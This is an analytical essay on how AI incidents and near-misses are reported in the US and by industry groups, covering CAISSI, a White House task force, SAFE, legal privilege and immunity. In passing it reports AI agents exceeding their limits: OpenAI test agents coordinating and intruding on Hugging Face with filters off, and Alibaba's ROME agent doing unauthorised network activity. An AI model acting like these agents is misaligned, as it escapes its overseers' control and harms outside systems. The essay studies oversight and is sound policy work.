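On paper, CAISSI's role resembles NASA's in aviation, because NIST sets standards and does not punish anyone, but developers have reasons to hesitate to report to it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to the White House.

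Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre money and influence, but those ties could also make it harder for a developer to trust that only engineers will see a candid account. The FAA's own reporting scheme for pilots failed in 1975 because of a similar lack of trust.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will update its main guidance on responding to incidents, possibly with a separate part on harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST also plans to set up a group where organisations can exchange lessons. Such a group might help CAISSI interpret what it receives.

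### What the White House can require

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

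Hoefer reports that within days the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the statement did not create a legal duty, because a task force can't make law. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force was still considering mandatory reporting in mid-October.

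The task force can, however, encourage other agencies to use existing laws. Kupor said it would coordinate with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts warned that this would be difficult, because legislators did not write the laws on product liability and hacking with AI models in mind. A developer that hides a near-miss therefore faces an uncertain penalty. A developer may still comply, particularly if it wants government contracts or expects Congress to act.

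At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The federal practices do not count an event as a control incident if a jailbreak was the main cause, so a developer may eventually have to follow two definitions. In November Michael was still working on the protocols with AI companies. The task force's recommendations to the president are due in the first half of February 2027.

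Michael's position creates a difficulty because the Pentagon also buys AI, and a developer might hesitate to describe its failures to a large customer. The Pentagon could answer that a customer has good reason to insist on knowing about them.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that could make near-misses harder to hide. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. An independent board is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. These commitments don't require the companies to report near-misses, but if the auditors read the logs of training and test runs, they may find some that the developer missed or wanted to keep quiet.

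### Channels between companies

Developers can also report to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another about exploitable flaws in models, threats to the models, and dangerous new capabilities.

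NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this kind of sharing, a continuing exchange meant for learning, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a government body. A member of the Forum can therefore take part in good faith without formally reporting a particular near-miss to anyone.

OpenAI's staff saw the first warnings in May 2026, but Anthropic, also a member of the agreement, searched its own test sessions only after the July intrusion became public. OpenAI may not have shared the early signs, perhaps because it hadn't understood them, or Anthropic may have received them and not acted. Either way, the news seems to have done more than the agreement to prompt Anthropic's search.

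A second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed something closer to a reporting system. It formed on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members by early August, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Members include Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Visa. The alliance's working group, which includes members from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, drafted a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August. The alliance joined the foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026).

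Under the draft, organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near-misses involving AI. The alliance would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across organisations, and publish guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to copy. No single company would control SAFE's findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that near-misses would be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

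SAFE would accept reports from companies that use AI agents as well as those that build them, so a victim could report an agent without knowing who owned it. SAFE would be much less useful without the leading developers, and InfoCom's incomplete list of members includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The draft gives SAFE no power to grant immunity and leaves existing legal duties in place. A company could therefore tell SAFE about a near-miss and later have that account used against it in court.

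### Why a company's lawyers advise silence

Hoefer points out that the most useful reports also create the most legal risk for the companies that write them. A candid report records much the same things that a plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

Legal protection matters for near-miss reports because an honest report can become the best evidence of negligence after a later accident, even though nobody was hurt in the near-miss and so nobody can sue over it. If OpenAI had sent the government a full report on the message board in May, anyone suing over the July intrusion could have used it to argue that the company knew its agents were coordinating and carried on testing.

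The federal practices may increase this fear. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts to treat the practices as a benchmark of reasonable care, even though they are voluntary. They also note that the agencies did not address privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications out of court, and advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

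Lawyers' efforts to protect companies from lawsuits have made it harder to learn from ordinary data breaches. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who handle breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told outside investigators not to recommend improvements, and limited who in the client's company could see the conclusions. If AI developers follow the same advice, engineers on the next project may never learn what went wrong on the last one. The study is the clearest evidence that fear of lawsuits damages learning, though it concerns attacks by outsiders.

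Legal privilege covers communications with lawyers and some documents prepared for litigation, but not the underlying facts. If a developer keeps the logs that the agencies ask for, a court can order the developer to produce them. Staying silent about a near-miss mainly withholds the engineers' explanation of the logs, which is the part other developers most need.

### Why critics reject immunity

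Justin Philip Flores makes the opposing argument in a reader comment on *Safe for Whom?*, an article about SAFE that Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, wrote for CircleID. Flores argues that pilots report to NASA because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies after a summer of escapes. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray, but outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the developer chooses to tell them, so a body that relies on volunteers has little leverage.

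Flores mentions ROME, an agent developed at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected the agent's unauthorised activity, which the team first assumed was an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. They described the episode as part of a much longer research paper, and the press did not notice it for months. The case supports Flores's point that outsiders can see very little, but it also shows that some researchers publish embarrassing events even without immunity.

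The pilots' waiver was meant for mistakes like Accascina's. He once clipped restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction and he thought he had been cleared to enter. NASA's scheme protected him because his mistake was inadvertent. An inadvertent mistake by an AI developer is harder to define. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but its staff did decide to switch off safety filters and to run those tests without the monitoring used elsewhere. A waiver that depended only on whether the agent's action was uninstructed would excuse a developer for its managers' deliberate choices.

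US aviation and environmental regulators also offer leniency to companies that disclose their own violations, so the critics have a weaker case when they say that aviation's leniency was only for individuals. Southwest's misuse of the airline programme justifies strict conditions and outside checks, but it does not prove that companies can never deserve leniency.

The low chance of detection can also support either side. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, events that are harder to detect warrant more leniency. On that reasoning, the secrecy that makes critics distrust AI developers is a reason to offer them more leniency. However, American law punishes few AI near-misses, so immunity from fines would cost the government little but probably produce few reports. Developers have more to lose from lawsuits and bad publicity, but immunity from lawsuits would leave a website's owner to pay for damage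 caused by somebody else's AI agent.

For this reason the kind of protection matters more than whether there is any.

| Protection for the report | What it prevents | What the developer still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public records laws | Journalists and competitors obtaining the report on request | A court ordering its release |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | Plaintiffs or prosecutors quoting it in court | The same facts proved from logs and witnesses |
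| Leniency from regulators | Some or all fines | Lawsuits and criminal charges |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Claims for damages | Bad publicity, and rules written in response |

A ban on using reports as evidence seems to suit near-misses best. Congress included one in its 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which keeps the reports out of court but not the underlying facts. A similar ban for AI would let engineers write frankly without excusing the developer for what happened. However, a victim of a later accident would lose one way of proving that the developer had been warned. Congress could reduce this problem by removing the protection from developers that report a danger and then do nothing about it.

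### The administration changes its approach

In October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Companies that use AI agents may also bear some of this liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article, notes that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those customers would then have their own reasons not to report the mistakes.

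In November the task force took a softer line, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story based on an unnamed official, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences.

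In the July case, the first version could have helped OpenAI and the second would have helped Hugging Face. Protecting victims is easier to justify, and it might also do more to reveal developers' near-misses. A company that doesn't fear punishment for weak defences is more likely to report that an agent broke in, which makes it harder for the agent's developer to keep the incident secret.

Under either version, the task force can urge federal agencies to hold back, but it can't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutors. A 12-month promise is also short, because reports stay on file after it expires. Developers may also notice that Ferguson helps lead the task force while his agency, according to Shorouk News, is preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety.

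### Confidential reports, public lessons

Accascina proposes a middle course that keeps reports confidential but makes the lessons public. He wants any exception to be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited. The organisation that had the incident could correct errors and point out real dangers in publishing, but would not have the final say. He criticises SAFE's draft for admitting governments only as "non-controlling observers", and wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define categories and distribute findings. When Flores asked about leverage, he answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now. This modest claim doesn't explain why a reluctant developer would contribute.

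The Eurasia Review article suggests that the record describe the agent's original task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, and the evidence for this. It would also cover how people detected and contained the event, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which testing resumed. Investigators should keep their observations separate from their theories about what the agent intended. Regulators and affected operators could receive the full technical report, and the public could read a summary.

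This would work well for lessons that apply to many developers, such as a network filter that agents can get around. But SAFE would face the same problem as California's annual summaries, because so few companies train the largest models. Removing enough detail to hide the company may also remove what engineers need. A summary also can't replace a direct warning to the people affected, such as the residents near the Bayer plant, who needed to know that night what was burning.

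### What researchers propose

Two years before the incidents of 2026, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from members of the public. They set out the scheme in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Including public reports now looks especially sensible, since outside researchers exposed the German wiki case.

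Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices that the designers of any reporting scheme must make: its policy goal, who reports and who receives the reports, what type of incident counts, whether harm must have occurred, how reporting is enforced, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. They then examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to see when each choice might suit AI. They did not recommend one design for every purpose. A regulator that wants to punish violations needs names and enforcement powers, while a body that wants engineers to explain a near-miss may learn more without them.

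The White House's plans combine two goals: policing companies and hearing from them candidly. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and in the same interview he asked for a candid and comprehensive dialogue with companies. Nuclear regulators also wanted both, but they kept mandatory event reports separate from the franker accounts that went to the industry's own institute.

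According to Hoefer's summary, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, argued in 2026 for extending reporting regimes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Covering near-misses would fill the gap identified in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which found that most official definitions of an incident require harm. The two parts of GovAI's proposal depend on each other. If a law required developers to report near-misses but left every report open to plaintiffs, developers would have reason to define near-misses narrowly and describe them briefly. If a law protected reports but didn't require them, developers could still choose whether to report, as they can now under SAFE and the federal practices.
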